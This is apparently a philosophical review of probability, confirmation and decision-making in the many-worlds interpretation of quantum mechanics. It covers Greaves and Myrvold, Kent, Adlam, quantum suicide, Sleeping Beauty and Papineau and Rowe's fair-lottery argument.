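A rule for betting is useful to people who already believe in many worlds but, as Saunders notes, it gives nobody else a reason to believe in them.

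Suppose a physicist is equally confident of two theories. In one, there is a single world and the chance of "up" is 0.5. In the other, the world branches and the weight of "up" is 0.64. She sees "up". If she reasons that "up" was certain to occur if the branching theory is true, she will raise her confidence in that theory to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67%. But she would also have reached 67% if she had seen "down", and no theory should gain support from every possible result.

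Greaves says she should use the weight instead. Her confidence in the branching theory then rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.5), or 56%, if she sees "up", and falls to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.5), or 42%, if she sees "down". Greaves defends this with a "Dutch book" argument. Bayesians hold that anyone who plans to revise her beliefs in a different way will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose her money. Someone who cares to degree p about the branch where an event occurs will pay as much for a bet on it as someone who believes to degree p that it will occur. A bookmaker can therefore sell the same bets to a believer in branching who plans to revise her beliefs in a different way, and she will lose money on every branch.

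With Wayne Myrvold, Greaves developed this into a general theory of evidence, which Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, describes and criticises. Its main steps are:

1. An agent has preferences among bets on experiments, but does not know which theory is true or whether the world branches.
2. If her preferences satisfy certain axioms, adapted from Leonard Savage's theory of choice under uncertainty, she acts as if each result had a definite weight. In a one-world theory these weights are chances, and in a branching theory they are branch weights.
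3. She treats the runs of an experiment as repetitions of the same thing, and revises her opinions by the usual Bayesian rule.
4. After many runs she is almost certain that the weight of each result is close to the frequency she has observed.

None of these steps depends on how many of the possible results occur. They provide the kind of support that Papineau's inferential link needs, and they are equally available to both sides.

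It also raises the question of what the Deutsch-Wallace theorem is for. Dawid and Thébault have called it redundant for all practical purposes, and Brown and Ben Porath take that complaint seriously. If people can learn from frequencies which numbers to bet by, they may not need a proof. Observers on "deviant" branches, where the frequencies are far from the weights, will infer the wrong weights and bet by those, and the theorem cannot prevent this. March, in *Is the Deutsch-Wallace theorem redundant*, replies that Everettians need the theorem to make the Born rule a prediction of their theory. Papineau does not need to take a side, because he never claimed to predict the rule.

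### Explaining the frequencies

Albert thinks that talk of betting and caring misses the point because it doesn't explain why, say, about 640 of a thousand electrons come out up. When someone in Oxford suggested that we see these frequencies because of the branch we are on, he replied, "Here's a way to explain everything: everything happens with certainty." Another questioner compared the Born frequencies to the jumbled order of a shuffled pack, which we expect because most orders are jumbled. Albert answered that we are ignorant of the cards' exact initial conditions, whereas the many-worlds view contains neither ignorance nor randomness.

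The best Everettian answer is Papineau's. A one-world physicist explains the 640 by saying that a number close to it was very probable. If that is a good explanation, it is unclear why "almost all the weight is on such branches" is a bad one. Saunders likewise thinks that any difficulty left after Greaves and Myrvold's work applies to every theory of chance. Albert can still object that a chance favours one result over others that never happen, whereas weights are assigned to results that all happen.

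Kent cites Papineau for the charge of a double standard and argues that the two cases are different. He imagines a universe that contains a machine with a red button. When someone presses it, the universe vanishes and two successors replace it, identical except that the machine has printed a 0 in one and a 1 in the other. The branches have no weights, but the inhabitants mistakenly think they do and try to measure them by Greaves and Myrvold's method. Those who have seen 80% zeros conclude that 0 has a weight of 0.8, and that branches like their own contain nearly all the weight. Those who have seen 30% zeros are just as sure that the weight is 0.3. In another version, the beings who run these universes write a number in the sky of each successor. The branches now have weights, but these give nobody a reason to choose or believe anything.

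Two more of Kent's examples separate caring from evidence. In the first, each press creates three copies of the universe with a 0 and one with a 1. After 100 presses, about 80% of the copies contain between 70 and 80 zeros, so most inhabitants find roughly the right weight, ¾. In the second, each press creates one universe of each kind, but people in the universe with the 0 feel every pleasure and pain three times as intensely, which is also a reason to care three times as much about what happens there. After 100 presses, only about 0.004% of these universes contain between 70 and 80 zeros, so hardly anyone finds the right weight. A good measure of how much to care may therefore be useless as a guide to what we should expect to see.

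An Everettian should concede that a number doesn't matter just because someone can attach it to a branch, but she can add that amplitudes are part of the physical state and determine how its parts interfere. Duhamel and Raymond-Robichaud (2011), in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland*, reply that Kent's worries about many worlds apply to single-world interpretations too. For example, if there were one universe and no law governed the machine, someone who saw 80% zeros would still infer a probability of 0.8. Kent answers that this person would at least have described all the results there are, whereas the Everettian knows that other observers have different results.

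Kent also suggests how believers in one world could manage without chances. They might theorize that between 5,400 and 7,400 of 10,000 electrons come out up, and that the results can't be described much more simply than by listing them. Results outside that range would then refute the theory, not just be improbable. This is an attractive account of testing, but Everettians can't use it, because every sequence occurs on some branch. It also helps little with the decision link, because someone with a single £50 ticket learns nothing from the theory about whether her own electron will come out up.

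Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, attacks Papineau's 2010 chapter directly. Anyone who tests a probabilistic theory has to assume that the frequencies she has observed are close to the real probabilities. Adlam thinks the Principal Principle justifies this assumption if there is only one world, since a long run will very probably have such frequencies, and we should be confident of what is very probable. The principle needs no further defence because it is part of what "probability" means. But squared amplitudes are physical quantities that Everettians define without mentioning belief, so Everettians need an argument that our degrees of belief should match them.

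But if a probability is by definition whatever ought to guide belief, the one-world physicist must still show that something in the world fits the definition. Adlam grants that most one-world theories don't say what that something is, and calls them incomplete but not incoherent. It would be strange if Everettians were worse off because they have named a candidate.

Adlam also argues that an Everettian who sees "up" learns only which branch she is on, and that such information should never change her beliefs about the world as a whole. Greaves's rule conflicts with that principle, so Everettians have to reject the principle. Adlam warns that rules like Greaves's can lead people to favour theories with ever more observers, whatever the evidence. Branching alone cannot have this effect under Greaves's rule, because the weights sum to 1 however many branches there are. In the example above,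 seeing "down" counted against the branching theory.

Wallace lists Albert, Price and Adlam among the philosophers who judge many worlds by prior convictions, and he thinks successful physics should normally prevail over such convictions. This misses Adlam's point that the experiments might not count as successes if many worlds were true. Wallace's earlier paper contains a better reply, that even in one world a good rule for learning from evidence can be certain to mislead somebody. Saunders illustrates this with lightning. But we accept such a rule because it misleads so few people. The successors whom the Born rule misleads have little weight, and Adlam and Kent still want to know why weight should matter to what is true as well as to what we choose.

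## Quantum suicide, Sleeping Beauty and fair lotteries

If branch weights function as chances, an Everettian should make the same choices as someone who believes in one world, and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence. Papineau defends this claim for choices that risk death and for the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, but he now thinks it fails for some lotteries. These arguments are in his other papers, not in "A Fair Deal for Everettians". He wrote about death in 2003 and 2004, about Sleeping Beauty in 2009 with Víctor Durà-Vilà, and about lotteries in 2022 and 2023 with Thomas Rowe.

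### Joining Schrödinger's cat

The physicist Erwin Schrödinger imagined a cat in a sealed box that fills with poison if a radioactive atom decays. The philosopher Peter Lewis (2000), in *What is it like to be Schrodinger's cat?*, imagines an invitation to join the cat for an hour, with a 50% risk of death. Anyone who refuses runs a significant risk of a nasty but non-fatal punishment.

Most people would refuse. Peter Lewis argues that an Everettian should get in, because her only successor will climb out unharmed. Papineau replies that this depends on which outcomes she considers. A *successors-only rule* includes only what her successors will experience, while an *all-branches rule* includes every outcome in proportion to its weight, whether or not she is there to experience it.

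Suppose that being unharmed is worth 10 to her, death −1000 and the punishment −20, and that refusing carries an even chance of the punishment. Then her options are worth:

- refusing, under either rule: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5
- getting in, under the successors-only rule: 1 × 10 = 10
- getting in, under the all-branches rule: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −495

Someone who believes in one world makes the all-branches calculation, so Peter Lewis needs a reason for Everettians to make the other calculation. Papineau looks for such a reason and finds none that works.

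Papineau denies that only experiences have value, since people can care whether a secret garden will flourish after their death, even if nobody will ever see it. Even if a future without experiences were worth nothing, it would still count in the calculation. If death is worth 0, getting in is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so she should turn the invitation down if she could have a safe hour worth 8 instead. Under the successors-only rule, getting in is worth 10, so she would still accept. A believer in one world who valued death at 0 would also get 5, so valuing death at 0 can't be a special problem for Everettians.

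Peter Lewis's own explanation is that the probabilities need rescaling. We ignore the branches without a successor and divide the weight of each remaining branch by their total. Here that gives 0.5/0.5 = 1, so survival is certain. Papineau calls this premature, because the choice comes earlier, on a branch from which survival has a probability of only 50%. The successor who climbs out will rightly be certain that she survived, because by then she will be on a branch where she did.

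Rescaling also has the ugly consequence that, before the experiment, she should sometimes want an injured successor dead, even though that successor would much rather live. If a box has weights of 0.5 for death, 0.4 for no harm (worth 10) and 0.1 for an injury (worth −20), the rescaled chances are 0.8 of no harm and 0.2 of injury, and getting in is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the box also killed the injured successor, getting in would be worth 10. Wallace objected to the fatness rule because it led to conflicts like this. There is no conflict if death comes at the very moment of branching, since then no injured successor ever exists.

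The remaining possibility is that she dies on no branch. Some supporters of "many minds" think that the quantum state divides into definite branches only because minds experience parts of it as definite. Papineau accepts that she would then have no reason to stay out, at least if nobody else's mind could sustain the fatal branch. But most Everettians explain branching by decoherence, which does not depend on minds, and Peter Lewis meant his argument to apply to them too.

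### Expecting to survive

David Lewis reached a similar conclusion in his 2001 lecture. He thought that the intensities of branches should govern what we expect to experience, but that we should never expect the experience of being dead because "there is no such experience" (quoted in the 2007 blog post *Expecting Immortality*). Almost any danger leaves some branch of tiny weight on which the victim survives. An Everettian should therefore expect to live for ever, perhaps in a terrible state. *Expecting Immortality* sensibly suggests that we can fail to expect any further experiences without expecting an experience of nothing.

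David Lewis said this was a reason to wish the many-worlds view false. Papineau thinks it would be a reason to believe the view false, if it really followed from it. He argues that we presumably evolved to fear death because this served our ancestors' interests, and it would be odd if recklessness had served them much better. This argument seems weak, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring, whether or not it is good for the individual. But Papineau doesn't need the argument, since he denies that anything about death follows from the many-worlds view.

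Paul Tappenden replied to Papineau in 2004, and O'Brien (2025) replied to Papineau in detail in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*. O'Brien distinguishes the question of what will happen, which the Born rule settles, from the question of where I should expect to find myself. He thinks the second question is conditional: given that I shall have successors, what will they experience? Branches where I have no successors are irrelevant to it, just as futures in which I have no child are irrelevant to what sort of home I could give a child.

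But believers in one world can ask conditional questions too. A patient may wonder how she will feel if she survives an operation, and the answer doesn't settle whether she should have it. The difference in many worlds is that some survivor is certain to exist. O'Brien argues that when only her own experience is at stake, an agent may care just about the branches where she survives, and that Wallace's theorem cannot prove her irrational. He may be right, but Papineau needs only the weaker claim that Everettians are free to care about the fatal branches as well, which O'Brien accepts.

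Schrödinger's box is a poor example for the successors-only rule. The poison takes time to kill, so the fatal branch contains a successor for a while, and she may have a horrible experience. O'Brien limits his argument to deaths that coincide with branching. His example is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and kill people before they could notice it.

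Papineau also denies, as O'Brien reports it, that surviving is evidence for many worlds. Suppose someone is equally confident of one world and of many, and survives ten rounds in the box. In one world the chance of this was 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, while in many worlds some survivor was certain to exist. If she compares those probabilities, she will become 99.9% confident of many worlds. On his view, she has learned that *she* survived, which was no more likely in many worlds than in one, so she should remain at 50%.

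O'Brien objects that this works only if there are hidden facts about who is who. Someone who sees "up" could have been the observer who saw "down", but after the box there is no dead observer the survivor could have been, so she seems to learn nothing from "I am the survivor". He adds that Papineau's reasoning would rule out a popular explanation of why the constants of physics permit life, which is that many universes exist with different constants and we could only find ourselves in a hospitable one. Papineau has shown some sympathy for that explanation.

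An Everettian might avoid the hidden facts by planning in advance how to revise her beliefs, as Greaves recommends. She would assign survival 1/1,024 under both theories, since that is its chance in one and its weight in the other, so surviving would leave her 50% confident in each. But in planning this way she already counts the branches on which she dies, so the plan will not persuade anyone who starts from the successors-only rule.

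### Sleeping Beauty

Adam Elga introduced the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to philosophers in 2000. On Sunday, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and in between they give her a drug that makes her forget the first awakening. When she wakes, not knowing which day it is, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

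"Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew that she would wake up. "Thirders" say 1/3, because in 1,000 repetitions about 500 awakenings would follow heads and about 1,000 would follow tails. Wilson (2014), in *Everettian Confirmation and Sleeping Beauty*, defends another of Elga's arguments for 1/3. The researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, since they don't need the result until Tuesday. If Beauty knew it was Monday, she should give heads a probability of 1/2, as for any fair toss still to come. So heads-and-Monday is as likely as tails-and-Monday. Tails-and-Monday is as likely as tails-and-Tuesday, because she can't tell them apart. The three possibilities are therefore equally likely, and only one of them includes heads, so the probability of heads is 1/3.

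Most philosophers who have written about the puzzle are thirders. Peter Lewis, in *Quantum Sleeping Beauty*, argues that Everettians can't be. He removes the coin, so that the researchers always wake Beauty on both days, and compares her with a blindfolded Everettian who measures an electron with equal weights for up and down. Each has two later selves who share no new memories, and neither later self knows which one she is. Yet the Everettian gives "I shall see 'up'" a probability of 1/2 beforehand, while Beauty is certain on Sunday that she will wake on Monday.

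Peter Lewis sees no good reason for Beauty and the Everettian to reason differently. An Everettian who reasoned like Beauty would have to abandon the Born rule, so Beauty must reason like the Everettian. With the coin restored, she should act as if a second toss decided between Monday and Tuesday after tails. The probabilities are then 1/2 for heads-and-Monday and 1/4 each for tails-and-Monday and tails-and-Tuesday. She expects to wake just once whatever happens, so she learns nothing about the coin from waking, and her probability for heads should stay at 1/2. Papineau does without uncertainty, but that doesn't avoid the conclusion. His Everettian still has to act as if she were uncertain, so on waking she should accept an even bet on heads.

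Papineau and Durà-Vilà reply in *A thirder and an Everettian* that two awakenings on one branch are not like two branches. After tails, Beauty wakes on both days in the same course of events, so each awakening has a probability of 1. A spin measurement produces two courses of events, each with a weight of 1/2. Peter Lewis answers that such differences in what the world is like can't matter if the agent's knowledge has the same structure in both cases. But Papineau and Durà-Vilà point out in *Reply to Lewis* that even if there is only one world, people set their credences by the objective chances, which depend on what the world is like.

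This is a good answer to Peter Lewis, whose argument relies on what Beauty should think on Sunday. Wilson complains that the answer doesn't explain why days should differ from branches once she is awake and doesn't know the day. The complaint is fair, and it matters for versions of the argument that start from her awakening.

The Sleeping Beauty analogy is a bigger problem for Lev Vaidman's account of probability, which starts from self-locating uncertainty. While the result is hidden, a successor who doesn't know her branch should assign "up" a probability of 1/2. Vaidman says the person before the split should assign 1/2 too, because she and her successors know essentially the same things. But Beauty's later selves are ignorant too, because they don't know what day it is. If later ignorance can justify an earlier probability, then on Sunday Beauty should give only 1/2 to waking on Monday,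 even though she knows that she will. Papineau bases the probability directly on the branch weights, so Beauty's ignorance on Monday doesn't affect what she should believe on Sunday.

Papineau and Durà-Vilà are not sure that Vaidman's reasoning extends to Beauty, and say that if it does, Everettians should prefer a different account. Peter Lewis declined to use the argument because he doubted that Vaidman reasons this way. Vaidman is a thirder. According to an abstract on PhilArchive, he, Berry Groisman and Na'ama Hallakoun reached 1/3 in 2013 by considering each world's "measure of existence". If the coin toss is a quantum event, for instance, each of the three awakenings lies on a branch of weight 1/2, so the one after heads has a third of the total. The Monday and Tuesday awakenings after tails each get the full weight of the tails branch, which suggests how Vaidman could resist the analogy.

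### Evidence from being one observer among many

On waking, a thirder becomes more confident that the coin landed tails, because tails brings more awakenings. Many worlds similarly brings more observers, so if the cases were alike, every result would support many worlds. Greaves's rule is meant to solve this problem. The philosopher Darren Bradley remarks that the ancients could then have confirmed the many-worlds view by observing the weather. He thinks Everettians can avoid this, but only by reasoning in a way that makes them halfers.

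Wilson accepts the part about many worlds. He imagines an observer called Wombat, who is unsure whether there is one world or many. Wombat measures an electron, with equal weights for "up" and "down", and sees "up". He has learned the result of one particular observation among those that occurred, not just that *somebody* saw "up", and on either theory the probability that this observation would be "up" was 1/2. So the result supports neither theory. Wilson notices a gap in Bradley's argument for the 1/2. It seems to need a rule that observers who can't tell themselves apart should give each possibility the same credence, and that rule contradicts the Born rule when the weights are unequal. Wilson instead bases the 1/2 on the physical symmetry between two branches of equal weight.

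Beauty's case is different, in his view, because a chance event decides how often she wakes. On Sunday she should match her credence in heads to the known chance. After waking, she can't rule out that it is Tuesday, and being awake on Tuesday would mean that the coin had landed tails. She may therefore have inadmissible evidence, and the Principal Principle no longer requires her credence to be 1/2. No chance event decided whether Wombat lives in one world or many, so he has no such reason to change his mind.

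Wilson tests this with a theory on which God tosses a fair coin at each measurement to decide whether to create a second branch. After a measurement, someone who believes this theory should reason like a thirder and be 2/3 confident that there are two branches. But she should not become more confident that the theory is true.

If Wilson is right, Everettians can be thirders and still test their theory in the normal way. But his explanation leads him to suspect that Beauty should answer 1/2 if the researchers replace the coin with a mathematical theorem she is 50% confident of. It is hard to believe that this would change the answer, since her possible awakenings would be exactly the same.

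### Fair shares across branches

In *The MWI and Distributive Justice*, Papineau and Rowe describe a choice that Everettians should make differently from other people, even though everyone agrees on the probabilities. Ann and Bill have a disease that will last a week. Ann's pain is 6 and Bill's is 4, and there is one indivisible dose of the drug that relieves it. Giving the dose to Ann brings 6 units of relief. A lottery that gives her a 60% chance and Bill a 40% chance brings an expected

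0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2

Some philosophers think the lottery is fairer, and that this makes up for the 0.8 units lost. Papineau and Rowe think this is wrong if there is only one world. If Bill loses, his 40% chance has done nothing for him; "Chances, as such, butter no parsnips." If he wins, Ann can complain that she is in worse pain than his for the sake of a chance that did her no good.

They contrast this with a disease that lasts a year and has one dose available each week. Giving Ann every dose brings 52 × 6 = 312 units of relief, and giving Bill 40% of the doses lowers the total to 270.4. But Bill actually gets some weeks free of pain. If that fairness is worth 100 units, as they suppose, sharing is better by 58.4 units.

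For an Everettian, a quantum lottery over the single dose is more like sharing out the year. Ann's successor gets the drug on a branch of weight 0.6, and Bill's gets it on a branch of weight 0.4. Relief actually goes to both, so the fairness is real too, and it may be worth more than the 0.8 units lost by not simply giving the dose to Ann. If fairness were valued at the same rate as in the year-long case, it would be worth about 1.9 units, and the lottery would beat giving the dose to Ann by 7.1 to 6. Papineau and Rowe claim only that fairness can sometimes outweigh the loss.

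One difficulty with the comparison is that the same Bill has both the good weeks and the bad ones over the year, whereas the lottery leaves one successor of Bill's with the drug and another with a week of pain. The second could make Ann's complaint that somebody else's relief is no good to him. According to O'Brien, the physicist Sean Carroll holds that one successor's gains don't compensate another for his losses, because after the split they are different people. Papineau and Rowe need it to matter to Bill, before the lottery, that some successor of his will benefit. Many Everettians would accept that, though the unlucky successor might not.

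Their argument does not affect the inferential link, and they keep the Born rule, which distinguishes their point from Price's concern for unlucky successors. The argument does affect the decision link. The lottery gives relief of 6 on one branch and 4 on the other, and no weighted average of those is above 6, so someone who values only what happens on each branch, taken separately, will never choose it. To prefer the lottery, she has to value how the relief is spread over both branches. She could add 1.9 units for fairness to each branch and still maximise expected utility, but then the value of one branch would depend on what happens on another, which Wallace wanted to exclude in reply to Price.

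Believers in one world who favour such lotteries do something similar, since they value an outcome partly for what could have happened instead. If they are right, both sides should hold the lottery, and parity holds even here. The two sides differ over the lottery only if chances are worth nothing in themselves, as Papineau and Rowe think. This is a disagreement about what is worth having, and the Everettian still needs the weights to judge whether a lottery is fair, since one with weights of 0.99 and 0.01 would hardly be fair to Bill. But if Papineau and Rowe are right, the decision link needs an exception for fairness in many worlds that it doesn't need in one.
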